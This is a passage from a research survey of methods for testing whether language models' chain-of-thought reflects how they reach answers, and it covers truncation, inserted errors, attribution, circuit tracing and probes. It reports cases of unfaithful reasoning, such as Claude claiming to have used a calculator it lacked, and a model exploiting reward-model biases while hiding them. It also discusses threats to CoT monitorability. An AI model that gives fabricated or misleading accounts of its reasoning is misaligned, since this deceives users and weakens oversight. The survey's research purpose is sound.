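log p(y | x, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(y | x, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

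The score covers step i and everything after it, so it does not single out one step.

In the mistakes test, another model altered one sentence of the CoT and the original model rewrote the rest from there. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a TV, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model had to find the share of the population with at least four. It had correctly multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%. After the other model changed 24% to 20% in the CoT, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

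The table shows how much the answers depended on the CoT in each test. A score of 0 means the answer stayed the same wherever Lanham and colleagues cut the CoT or inserted the mistake, and higher scores mean it changed more often.

| Questions | Truncation | Mistakes | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic problems) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
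| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The CoT changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA's algebra problems and less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. The model relied on the CoT most where it was least accurate without it, rather than where the CoT helped most. On LogiQA, CoT raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the answers depended on it more than they did on any other set except AQuA. On HellaSwag, CoT made the answers worse. AQuA questions have five options, so the model's 28% accuracy without CoT was little better than guessing,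 and almost any relevant text might have changed its answer.

The other two tests checked for hidden ways a CoT might help. A longer text gives a model more computing time, which it could use for reasoning it does not write down. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced the CoT with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest CoT for the question. The dots did not raise accuracy on any task, which agrees with the GPT-4 experiment in which asterisks replaced the results of each step. Zaman and Srivastava use only three dots when they apply this test to individual CoTs, because repeated filler gives less reliable measurements.

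The fourth test checked for information hidden in the choice of words. A model that had not seen the question paraphrased the beginning of each CoT, and the original model continued from the paraphrase. Accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit of CoT seems to have come from what the sentences meant. Both results are reassuring, but they concern a model that wrote four-sentence CoTs, and the tests were done before developers trained models to write long CoTs by rewarding correct answers.

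Lanham and colleagues then compared how often models of different sizes changed their answer when they used CoT. A model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than every other size on six. Smaller models gained little from CoT, probably because they could not reason well enough in writing. To vary difficulty directly, they also gave the models sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Answers stayed the same more often when the model was larger and when the sum was easier.

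They conclude that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model. The measurements don't quite support this, because a model that gets a sum right with and without a CoT gives the same answer both times, even if it used the CoT when it had one. They do caution that a CoT can influence the answer without being faithful, or the reverse.

The way a developer prompts for reasoning also affects how much the answer depends on it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied the truncation and mistakes tests to models that split a question into subquestions and answer those first. Corrupting this kind of reasoning changed the answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary CoT.

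### When an inserted mistake spreads

In the mistakes test, an unchanged answer can mean that the model ignored the mistake or that it corrected it. Jia and Mu separate these cases. They take CoTs of at least three steps that led to a correct answer, alter one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, delete everything after it and let the model continue. A judge model then sorts the results into three classes. In silent bypass, the model continues as if the step had been correct. In self-correction, it points out the error and recovers. In error propagation, it reaches a wrong answer after the altered step.

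The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, from 21,238 continuations.

| Questions | Accuracy before editing | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Errors spread more often on tasks that were harder for the model. This was also true within MMLU, where the question format and kinds of edit were constant. Errors spread in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern.

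Jia and Mu acknowledge that their comparison between datasets is flawed because the type of edit also differed. They had changed numbers and operators on GSM8K but inserted false statements on the other two sets, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. They partly repaired this by testing the missing combinations. False statements spread in 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, and changed numbers spread in 64.5% of cases on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. They attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of edit. This probably understates the effect of the type of edit, because false statements spread in less than a quarter of cases on the same arithmetic problems. Changed numbers spread far more often there, where the model still had to calculate with them.

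Some of the wrong answers may also be ordinary errors, since a model that gets 58% of questions right can fail on a second attempt from an unedited CoT. Jia and Mu found that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the inserted wording than those that bypassed the error, so at least part of the effect comes from the edit. The division between bypass and self-correction is much less certain, because the share of continuations counted as silent bypass, among those that did not propagate the error, ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the judge's instructions.

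In Jia and Mu's experiment, the high bypass rate on GSM8K shows that the answer seldom depended on any one line of the CoT. The answer could still depend on the rest of the CoT, because the model writes new steps after the altered one and can work out the right number on the next line and then use it. The experiment therefore does not establish their conclusion that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning and so the text carries no signal.

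In a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, fewer errors spread, and their spread was less strongly linked to difficulty. Jia and Mu attribute this to the model's training, which encouraged it to check its own work. A model like this may keep its answer after a mistake is inserted because it reasoned carefully, so researchers need to read what the model wrote after the mistake before concluding that the CoT had no effect on the answer.

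### Which steps change the outcome

Reasoning models write hundreds of steps, many of them checks and false starts, and a reader would like to know which ones mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure this without editing the text. They take a quantity called advantage from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the prompt plus the steps so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model will end with a given answer if it continues from s. Q(s, a) is the same probability after a is added to s. That answer can be the correct one or the one the model originally reached. Du and colleagues mostly use the original answer, because they want to explain what the model did whether or not it was right.

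To estimate these probabilities, they cut the CoT off at each step, let the model finish it 50 times, and count how often the model reaches the original answer. If 20 of 50 continuations reach it when the CoT is cut just before a step, and 35 of 50 when it is cut just after, the step's advantage is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

In their main example, a reasoning model working on a competition geometry problem writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and will check again. This has no effect on the probability of the final answer. About 85 steps later, it writes that the error may be in its coordinates for point A. It finds a wrong sign, and the probability rises from about 52% to about 94%. The two sentences look alike, and a reader could not tell from them that only the second helped the model solve the problem.

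An estimate from 50 continuations has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, so in a long CoT many steps would seem important by chance. Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting shifts across the whole series of estimates. They call a step consequential if it is at least 95% likely to have moved the probability by more than 0.1 in either direction.

They applied this to three small Qwen3 models on 180 mathematics problems, and to the smallest model in reasoning mode on a subset of those problems. Consequential steps were rare. In the smallest model, they made up about 2% of all steps without reasoning mode and a smaller share with it. Without reasoning mode, this model rarely checked its work or expressed uncertainty, but in correct solutions these steps were the most likely to be consequential. In wrong solutions, the statement of the final answer was the most likely to be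 consequential, which suggests that the model often made up an answer at the end. Responses to harder problems were more likely to contain at least one consequential step, in line with the results of Lanham and colleagues.

A step with no advantage can still be necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. Each written step contributes to the result, but none raises the probability of success, so every step scores zero. They also found that in 24% of the smallest model's responses, the probability of a correct answer stayed above 50% from the first step to the last, and that reasoning mode raised this share to 61%. They infer that these problems were effectively solved before the response began, but every continuation in their estimates includes a newly written CoT. A high starting probability therefore means that the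 model will reliably reach the answer if it can write out its reasoning. It might still fail if it had to answer at once, which truncation, unlike advantage, tests directly.

With 100 moral dilemmas, 58% of the small reasoning model's CoTs contained a consequential step. When the prompt included a planted hint, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of the CoTs contained a consequential step. In the example that Du and colleagues print, the probability of the hinted answer is close to 1 from the start, so the hint had already determined the answer and the reasoning that followed did not change it.

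### Finding the important steps by reading

Du and colleagues next tested whether four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, could find the consequential steps by reading a CoT. Each model rated every step from −1 to 1. The researchers scored the models by precision, the share of a model's selected steps that were consequential, averaged over shorter and longer selections. A random ranking scores about 0.02. Even a perfect reader could not reach 1, because the labels come from noisy estimates, so the researchers also calculated a realistic ceiling.

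Larger readers scored higher than smaller ones and better than chance, but the best still reached only a ninth of the ceiling on the main datasets and a sixth on a separate dataset. Training the readers on examples with known advantages helped, mainly for CoTs that ended in a wrong answer. On the main datasets, the trained readers scored 0.28 to 0.30 for these CoTs, about half the ceiling. For CoTs that ended in a right answer, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, against a ceiling of 0.51 to 0.64.

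The readers may have succeeded on wrong answers partly by picking the statement of the final answer, which is often consequential there and is easy to spot. Their results on right answers were weak, and after training the larger readers did no better than the smallest, which suggests that the text may not contain much of the information needed to identify consequential sentences. Still, all four readers were far weaker than the best current models, and the experiment did not test mathematicians. A stronger reader who could follow the geometry might see that a sign error in point A mattered more than a vague statement about checking the setup.

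### Attribution between steps

Resampling takes a lot of computation. A CoT of 300 steps needs about 15,000 continuations, each of which may be hundreds of steps long. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proposes AttriCoT, a method that needs less computation and applies feature attribution to the steps. It divides the prompt, the CoT and the answer into units, typically sentences or steps, and estimates how much each unit contributed to every later one.

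The method uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that express each variable in terms of its possible causes. There is one equation for each unit t that the model wrote:

Sₜ = Σ αₛ,ₜ I(xₛ) + Σ βᵢ,ₜ I(yᵢ) + γₜ + uₜ

Sₜ is the log probability of unit t, averaged over its tokens. I(xₛ) is 1 if part s of the prompt is present and 0 if it is missing, and I(yᵢ) is defined the same way for each earlier output unit. The coefficients α and β are the importance scores, γₜ is a constant, and uₜ stands for everything else.

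To estimate the coefficients, AttriCoT deletes one unit at a time, runs the model over the remaining text and records how the probabilities of the later units change. It then fits the equations by linear regression. Suppose "so x = 5" has an average log probability of −0.2 in the full text, −1.4 without the line "2x = 10" and −0.25 without the line "let me check". The scores of these two lines are then 1.2 and 0.05. (The numbers are made up.)

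During this process, the model only computes probabilities for existing text, with one run per deletion. A prompt of 10 sentences and a CoT of 300 steps requires a little over 310 runs, and these give a score for every pair of units. The resulting table shows, for instance, which earlier lines led to step 40 and which later lines depended on it.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five datasets covering school and competition mathematics, expert science questions, general knowledge and logic puzzles. They measured how the probability of the model's output changed as they perturbed units in order of importance. AttriCoT consistently did better than the alternatives. On GSM8K, its largest improvement over Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks one sentence at a time, ranged from 15% to 30% depending on the model. Its largest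 improvement over prompting a language model ranged from 70% to 165%.

The test favours AttriCoT over prompting because AttriCoT also works by removing text. With one deletion per step and no penalty on the coefficients, its scores are the changes that each deletion causes, so it is occlusion applied to steps instead of words. Like occlusion, it can underrate a step whose content appears elsewhere, which matters here because CoTs tend to repeat their intermediate results. Wei and colleagues also offer a version that deletes random pairs of steps and takes twice the compute, but its linear equations still have no term for two steps that matter only in combination.

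AttriCoT can nevertheless reveal dependencies that are not apparent from the text. A CoT may contain "therefore" where the next line hardly depends on the one before. The scores also cover the prompt. If a hint leads a model to argue for option C without mentioning the hint, the hint could score highly for the step where the argument turns towards C. Attribution for the final answer alone would probably miss this. The scores do not explain why one unit made another more likely, so they are most useful alongside the text. They also require the raw CoT and its token probabilities, so outsiders cannot use the method on most commercial models.

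Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare the two kinds of dependence. For each step, they identify the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows logically. They then measure how much information the model uses from this set to predict the step (D₂), and how much additional information it uses from the other earlier steps (D₁). The unfaithful share is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂). In the earlier sum, the line "42" follows from "30 + 12" alone, so any additional information the model uses from other lines counts towards D₁.

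On mathematics and on questions that combine several facts, the model's predictions were more uncertain when its answers had a larger unfaithful share. The share was not consistently related to whether the answer was right, so a correct answer does not indicate that the model followed the reasoning it wrote. The measure may be too strict because it covers the whole wording of a step. A model that takes its notation from an unrelated earlier line would score as less faithful, although this would not mislead a reader.

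### Models that need fewer written steps

If models need a CoT less as they improve, the text will become a weaker guide to their answers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, examines what drives this. It found that models reason better without a CoT when their base model has lower perplexity, and that some changes in architecture also help. A base model is a language model after its initial training on a large body of text and before any further training. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts new text:

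perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and better predictions lower it. The main aim of initial training is to lower perplexity, so developers improve reasoning without CoT whether or not they intend to.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two go together. The post also mentions a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes the text through the same layers several times before it produces a token. That would let the model carry out more steps in sequence before it has to write one down, and so raise the limit on which Korbak and colleagues' argument depends.

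Perplexity has recently begun to fall again. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a very large improvement by GPT-6.2 (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, most of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which depend on long CoTs. The comparison is rough because the models divide text into tokens differently and OpenAI used only a small amount of test text. But if it is broadly right, many of the reassuring results about CoT come from a time when models' ability to do without CoT was growing slowly.

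OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a CoT more controllable, meaning the model has more control over what the CoT contains. This is a separate problem because a model might still need written steps for a hard task but leave out the parts a reader would most want to see. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies and expects them to make more intelligent models harder to monitor through their CoT.

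A model that can answer without a CoT may still use the one it has written, and people give better models harder problems, for which a CoT may still be necessary. Anyone who can switch off a model's reasoning can repeat the simplest test of Lanham and colleagues on a particular question by asking several times for the answer alone. If the model keeps giving the same answer as it did with a CoT, the CoT may be a sound argument worth checking, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached that answer. If the model cannot reach the answer without writing, it probably needed at least some of the steps. The result holds only for the model tested, since its successor may be able to solve the same problem without a CoT.

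## Tracing inputs and internal computation to check the reasoning

If a model gives the same answer without its CoT, the answer has some other basis, which the CoT may not reveal. Researchers can look for that basis by measuring which input words influenced the answer or by tracing the computation inside the model, and then compare what they find with the CoT. They are then using attribution to check the self-explanation, not to replace it. AttriCoT's scores between steps can also be used for this comparison, but other methods allow a more direct one.

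### Comparing two profiles of the input

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, introduced CC-SHAP, which compares how much each part of the input contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. They argue that an explanation can be faithful only if these contributions are similar. If a professor's suggestion in the prompt decided the answer but had almost no effect on the explanation, the explanation probably doesn't describe why the model gave that answer.

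The method starts with the Shapley value φⱼ of each input token j for the answer. Dividing by the total size of all the values gives the token's share, which keeps its sign:

rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ |φᵢ|

The method then calculates these shares for every token of the explanation and averages them. This gives two profiles of the input, with shares cⱼ(P) for the prediction and cⱼ(E) for the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between them:

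CC-SHAP = Σ cⱼ(P) cⱼ(E) / ( √Σ cⱼ(P)² × √Σ cⱼ(E)² )

A score of 1 means the input tokens contributed in the same proportions both times, 0 means the two profiles are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

Take the question about cancer with the planted hint that points to fish, and suppose that only three words matter. Their Shapley values for the answer are 0.30 for "professor", 0.05 for "cancer" and 0.15 for "fish", which add up to 0.50. The explanation has just two tokens. (All the numbers are made up.)

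| Input word | Share for the answer | Share for explanation token 1 | Share for explanation token 2 | Average for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| professor | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| cancer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| fish | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The score is (0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (0.678 × 0.640), or about 0.44. The profiles differ most on "professor", which accounts for most of the answer and, on average, none of the explanation.

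Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP to 11 open models. The table covers 100 examples from each of three tasks: e-SNLI, disambigQA (working out what a pronoun refers to) and ComVE (finding the statement that goes against common sense). Each cell gives the number for the base model first, then the number for the version trained to chat or follow instructions. GPT-2 has no chat version.

| Model | e-SNLI, post-hoc | e-SNLI, CoT | disambigQA, post-hoc | disambigQA, CoT | ComVE, post-hoc | ComVE, CoT |
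|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.11 / 0.13 | −0.02 / 0.09 | −0.05 / 0.10 | −0.16 / 0.03 | −0.04 / −0.03 | 0.09 / −0.09 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.08 / 0.15 | −0.10 / 0.11 | −0.03 / 0.25 | 0.12 / 0.06 | −0.04 / 0.02 | −0.06 / −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 / 0.18 | −0.11 / 0.18 | −0.19 / 0.13 | −0.09 / 0.13 | −0.09 / 0.11 | 0.03 / 0.14 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.07 | −0.09 / 0.08 | −0.01 / −0.17 | 0.02 / 0.12 | 0.14 / 0.04 |
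| Falcon 40B | 0.10 / 0.01 | 0.15 / −0.03 | 0.20 / 0.24 | −0.21 / 0.08 | 0.11 / 0.10 | −0.04 / 0.12 |
| GPT-2 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

On a scale from −1 to 1, nearly all of these scores are close to zero. The post-hoc scores average 0.04 and the CoT scores 0.03, so by this measure writing the explanation first made almost no difference. Chat training raised the score in 16 of 18 comparisons for Llama and Mistral, but in only half of the Falcon comparisons. Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with model size.

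GPT-2 got the highest score, 0.35, on ComVE, where its accuracy was 49% and guessing would give 50%. The made-up explanation above scores higher than any model in the table, even though it ignores the hint that decided the answer. A high score therefore doesn't show that an explanation is good. A low score isn't clear evidence that an explanation is unfaithful either, because the model needs different input words to write an answer, which may be a single letter, than to write several sentences that repeat names and phrases from the question. Without a reference score for explanations known to be faithful, comparisons between models are easier to interpret than the scores themselves.

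### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness, and that the same is true of the earlier tests, including planted hints and edited CoTs. Those tests change a model's input and check whether its outputs are still consistent with each other. Faithfulness concerns the process behind the prediction, which the outputs alone do not show. A model could use entirely separate parameters to produce its answers and its explanations and still be consistent, or use the same parameters for both and contradict itself. Even someone who could see the parameters would have to decide how much overlap faithfulness requires.

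The test results support this argument. On e-SNLI, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations rated faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 hardly ever changed its answer, so it scored 98% to 100% on the tests that reward a stable answer and 0% or 1% on those that penalise one. Neither result had anything to do with the quality of its explanations.

However, the argument weakens the evidence from a passed test much more than the evidence from a failed one. If a hint changed the answer and the explanation gives other reasons, the explanation is misleading, regardless of which parameters were involved. The planted-hint test also does more than compare outputs, because when adding a hint changes the answer, the experimenter knows that the hint is one cause of it.

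CC-SHAP needs no planted cause, edited text or judge to read the explanation. But it inherits the limits of SHAP, including scores that depend on how the model handles text with words missing. For an input of 50 tokens, CC-SHAP samples only 101 of the roughly 10¹⁵ subsets. Sampling errors would tend to push the cosine towards zero, although Parcalabescu and Frank found that the scores varied little when they repeated the measurement. Measuring one example takes about four minutes. CC-SHAP also compares only the input tokens, so it does not measure how much an answer drew on the CoT.

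The profiles may be more useful than the score. Parcalabescu and Frank inserted a word into the input and found that the contributions to the explanation changed while the contributions to the answer stayed much the same, except in GPT-2, where neither changed much. In later work on models that also process images, they found that the image mattered more to the explanation than to the answer, and that this difference was larger for CoT than for post-hoc explanations. Neither result shows how the model got from the input to the answer. Finding that out requires looking inside the model.

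### What an attribution graph contains

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, produced particular answers. It uses attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the intermediate steps between a prompt and the next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build these graphs.

Many of a model's neurons respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the neurons compute. Its internal units are called features, but they are different from the input features that SHAP scores. The version for Claude has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at any one token. Many have a recognisable meaning, such as Texas or a number that ends in 6.

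For a given prompt, the graph has a node for each active feature, each input token and each likely output. The arrow from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

Here aₛ is the source's activation and w is the strength of its connection to the target. A source with an activation of 2 and a connection strength of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the target. The contributions that reach a feature add up to its input, much as Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. An attribution graph therefore applies feature attribution to every intermediate step, whereas SHAP attributes the output directly to the input.

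Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group related features by hand.

The graph describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested such hypotheses by changing the features in Claude itself. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude used the intermediate step, which it did not write down.

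### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. The graph shows two parallel computations. One estimates the size of the answer. In it, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit. In it, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

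They then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph shows that the last digit does come from 6 + 9, but that the model used a rough estimate instead of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while developing its own way of adding because training rewarded correct predictions.

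Comparing inputs may not reveal that Claude's explanation describes the wrong method. The answer and the explanation both depend on the digits of 36 and 59, so CC-SHAP could still give the explanation a high score.

The model gave this explanation after answering, so the result does not apply to a CoT in which the model writes out the carrying before it answers. Those written digits could become part of the computation, and a researcher would need to trace the CoT's tokens as well to find out whether they did.

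### Three chains of thought

Lindsey and colleagues traced some CoTs, including one for a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The resulting graph shows Claude computing the square root of 64, as its CoT implied, so this step was faithful.

Another problem required the cosine of 23423, which Claude cannot work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph shows no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it is true. They concede that Claude may have done some computation their method could not detect, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines.

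In the last case, Claude had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. Claude's CoT gives the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. In the graph, the 0.8 comes from dividing the user's 4 by the 5 in the next step. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made Claude less likely to write 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the number that the user suggested, Claude's CoT consistently arrived at the new one. In the square root case, Claude computed 8 whatever the user suggested.

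A planted-hint experiment would also have found that the answer followed the hint, but the graph shows how. The hint determined a particular intermediate number, which the CoT presented as the result of a calculation. Neither the CoT nor an attribution score for the user's 4 would reveal this.

The method has also revealed a cause that a model was trained not to mention. Another team had trained a variant of Claude to exploit the known biases of reward models, the programs that score responses during training, and had penalised it for mentioning those biases. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. When they removed the conversation format from the same 100 texts, the feature was active in only one. One of the biases favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features related to the biases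 cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%.

### What the graphs leave out

The researchers chose these cases from among their successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism.

Some of the loss comes from the transcoder, whose reconstruction error on Claude was 21.7%. Each graph includes error nodes that make up the difference, so its final output matches the model's, but nobody can interpret those nodes. Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. In a smaller model, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The substitute network's overall predictions were reasonably accurate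 one layer after a change but got much worse over further layers.

The graphs also don't explain why a model attends to one part of the text and not another, because the method treats the attention pattern on each prompt as given. In the cosine case, the graph shows how Claude used the user's 4 but not why it attended to the 4. Someone asking why a model deferred to a user would mainly want to know the latter.

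A graph can also show the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a toy model whose true computation was known. The transcoder replaced a chain of dependent steps with a sum of single steps, which produced the right output but not in the way the model did. The penalty that keeps most features inactive can encourage this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but the problem matters for CoT because a step missing from the graph might lead a researcher to conclude that a faithful CoT was made up.

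Finally, tracing is slow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, while a CoT can be thousands of words long. Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear guess about what they would find in the cosine problems, but an auditor of an ordinary CoT would not have one.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from internal states

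Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) made the method available for open-weight models. Others have since tried to replace the hours of reading graphs with a classifier. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* trained one on the structure of such graphs and found that it could predict errors in reasoning. The patterns that predicted errors differed between kinds of task. They also relate to whether a step is correct, which doesn't establish whether the CoT is faithful, since a faithful CoT can contain mistakes.

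*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called CIE-Scorer. It selects a few informative tokens in each sentence of a CoT and traces the computation behind only those tokens. It then builds two graphs with the sentences as nodes, one from the traced computation and one from the model's representation of the text. The more the graphs differ, the more likely the detector is to classify the CoT as unfaithful.

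On CoTs from Llama 3.1 8B, the detector classified 69% correctly for logic problems and 78% for questions about common misconceptions, while a language model that judged only the text got 53% and 61%. On algebra and biology, the detector got 77% to 78%, and the judge got 74% and 70%. The improvement looks smaller in F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The detector's F1 was only 1.4 to 4.2 points higher than that of the best earlier method on each dataset.

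Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate the model's internal state at each layer into the words that state makes the model more likely to produce. They compare faithful and unfaithful CoTs for the same question to find words that distinguish the two, then train a simple classifier, VERITAS, on how strongly those words register across the layers and over the course of the CoT. In faithful CoTs, the words stayed related to the problem and words about checking became more common towards the end, whereas in unfaithful CoTs, words about explaining and reporting became dominant early.

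Wang and colleagues report a 28.4% gain in balanced accuracy over a model judge. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful CoTs. The gain appears to be relative. With Qwen3, the average over five datasets rose from 0.575 to 0.749, or about 17 percentage points. Guessing gives 0.5, so the judge was barely better than chance. The improvement is substantial, but the error rate is still about a quarter.

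A more basic problem is that people labelled the CoTs in FaithCoT-Bench by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as reasons that seem to justify an answer already chosen. This benchmark supplied all of Shen and colleagues' data and most of Wang and colleagues'. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people cannot see whether an explanation matches the computation, so a detector trained on these labels may partly learn to predict what a careful reader would object to. The detector also has an advantage over the judge because it trains on labelled examples of the same kind.

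Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, detect unfaithful reasoning only weakly in some settings. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) trained probes to separate honest errors from unfaithful ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe ranked a random unfaithful error above a random honest one 67% of the time, on cases where tests based on the model's outputs had failed. For Qwen 2.5 7B, with 126 examples, the result was not statistically significant.

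*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) avoids human labels of faithfulness. It removed an article from a forecasting model's prompt, or added distracting material, and recorded how the forecast, the reasoning and a probe's reading changed. Over 1,792 cases, changes in the probe's reading correlated with changes in the forecast at 0.565, compared with 0.215 for changes in the reasoning text. In 107 cases the forecast moved while the reasoning stayed the same, and the probe's reading moved in the right direction in 78.5% of them. So the internal states contained a change that was missing from the text. However, running the model twice would also show that the forecast had moved, and the probe does not identify the cause.

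### A standard of evidence for claims about the inside

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for claims that a model's self-explanation draws on what caused its answer. The test case is a multiple-choice question that begins with a domain expert endorsing a wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate at which they chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in under 2% of explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

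The explanation may omit the cue either because the model does not use the cue when writing the explanation, or because it uses the cue without mentioning it. Three kinds of internal evidence seem to favour the second possibility. A few components of the model may carry most of the cue's effect. Copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation may change the explanation. A direction in the model's activation space may also indicate which option the expert named.

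Eftekharizadeh's objection is that each result could occur even if the identity of the cue played no part. Some components matter to any fluent text, and almost any foreign activation disturbs a model. The standard therefore pairs each intervention with a control that resembles it as closely as possible but contains no information about the cue:

specificity = Δ(intervention on the cue) − Δ(control)

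Δ measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change, scaled so that changing the cue itself would give a Δ of 1. If the intervention gives 0.10 and the control gives 0.07, only the difference of 0.03 is evidence about the cue.

None of the evidence from the three main models passed the controls. When Eftekharizadeh copied in activations from a run with the real cue, the output moved by 0.194, but it moved almost as much (0.189) with activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option. In Llama 3.2 3B, the direction reconstructed the differences between cues with an R² of 0.95, and changing the model's state along it had a clear effect. But when the same procedure was run with scrambled labels, it found a direction that reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. The claim would have passed the more usual control, a random direction that matches the general shape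 of the activations.

A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, passed on one measure, but the intervention and the control had changed its internal state by different amounts, which could explain why it passed. Changing the expert's choice also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer the model is explaining, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the cue is "not established", because the explanation might use the cue through a route the experiment did not test.

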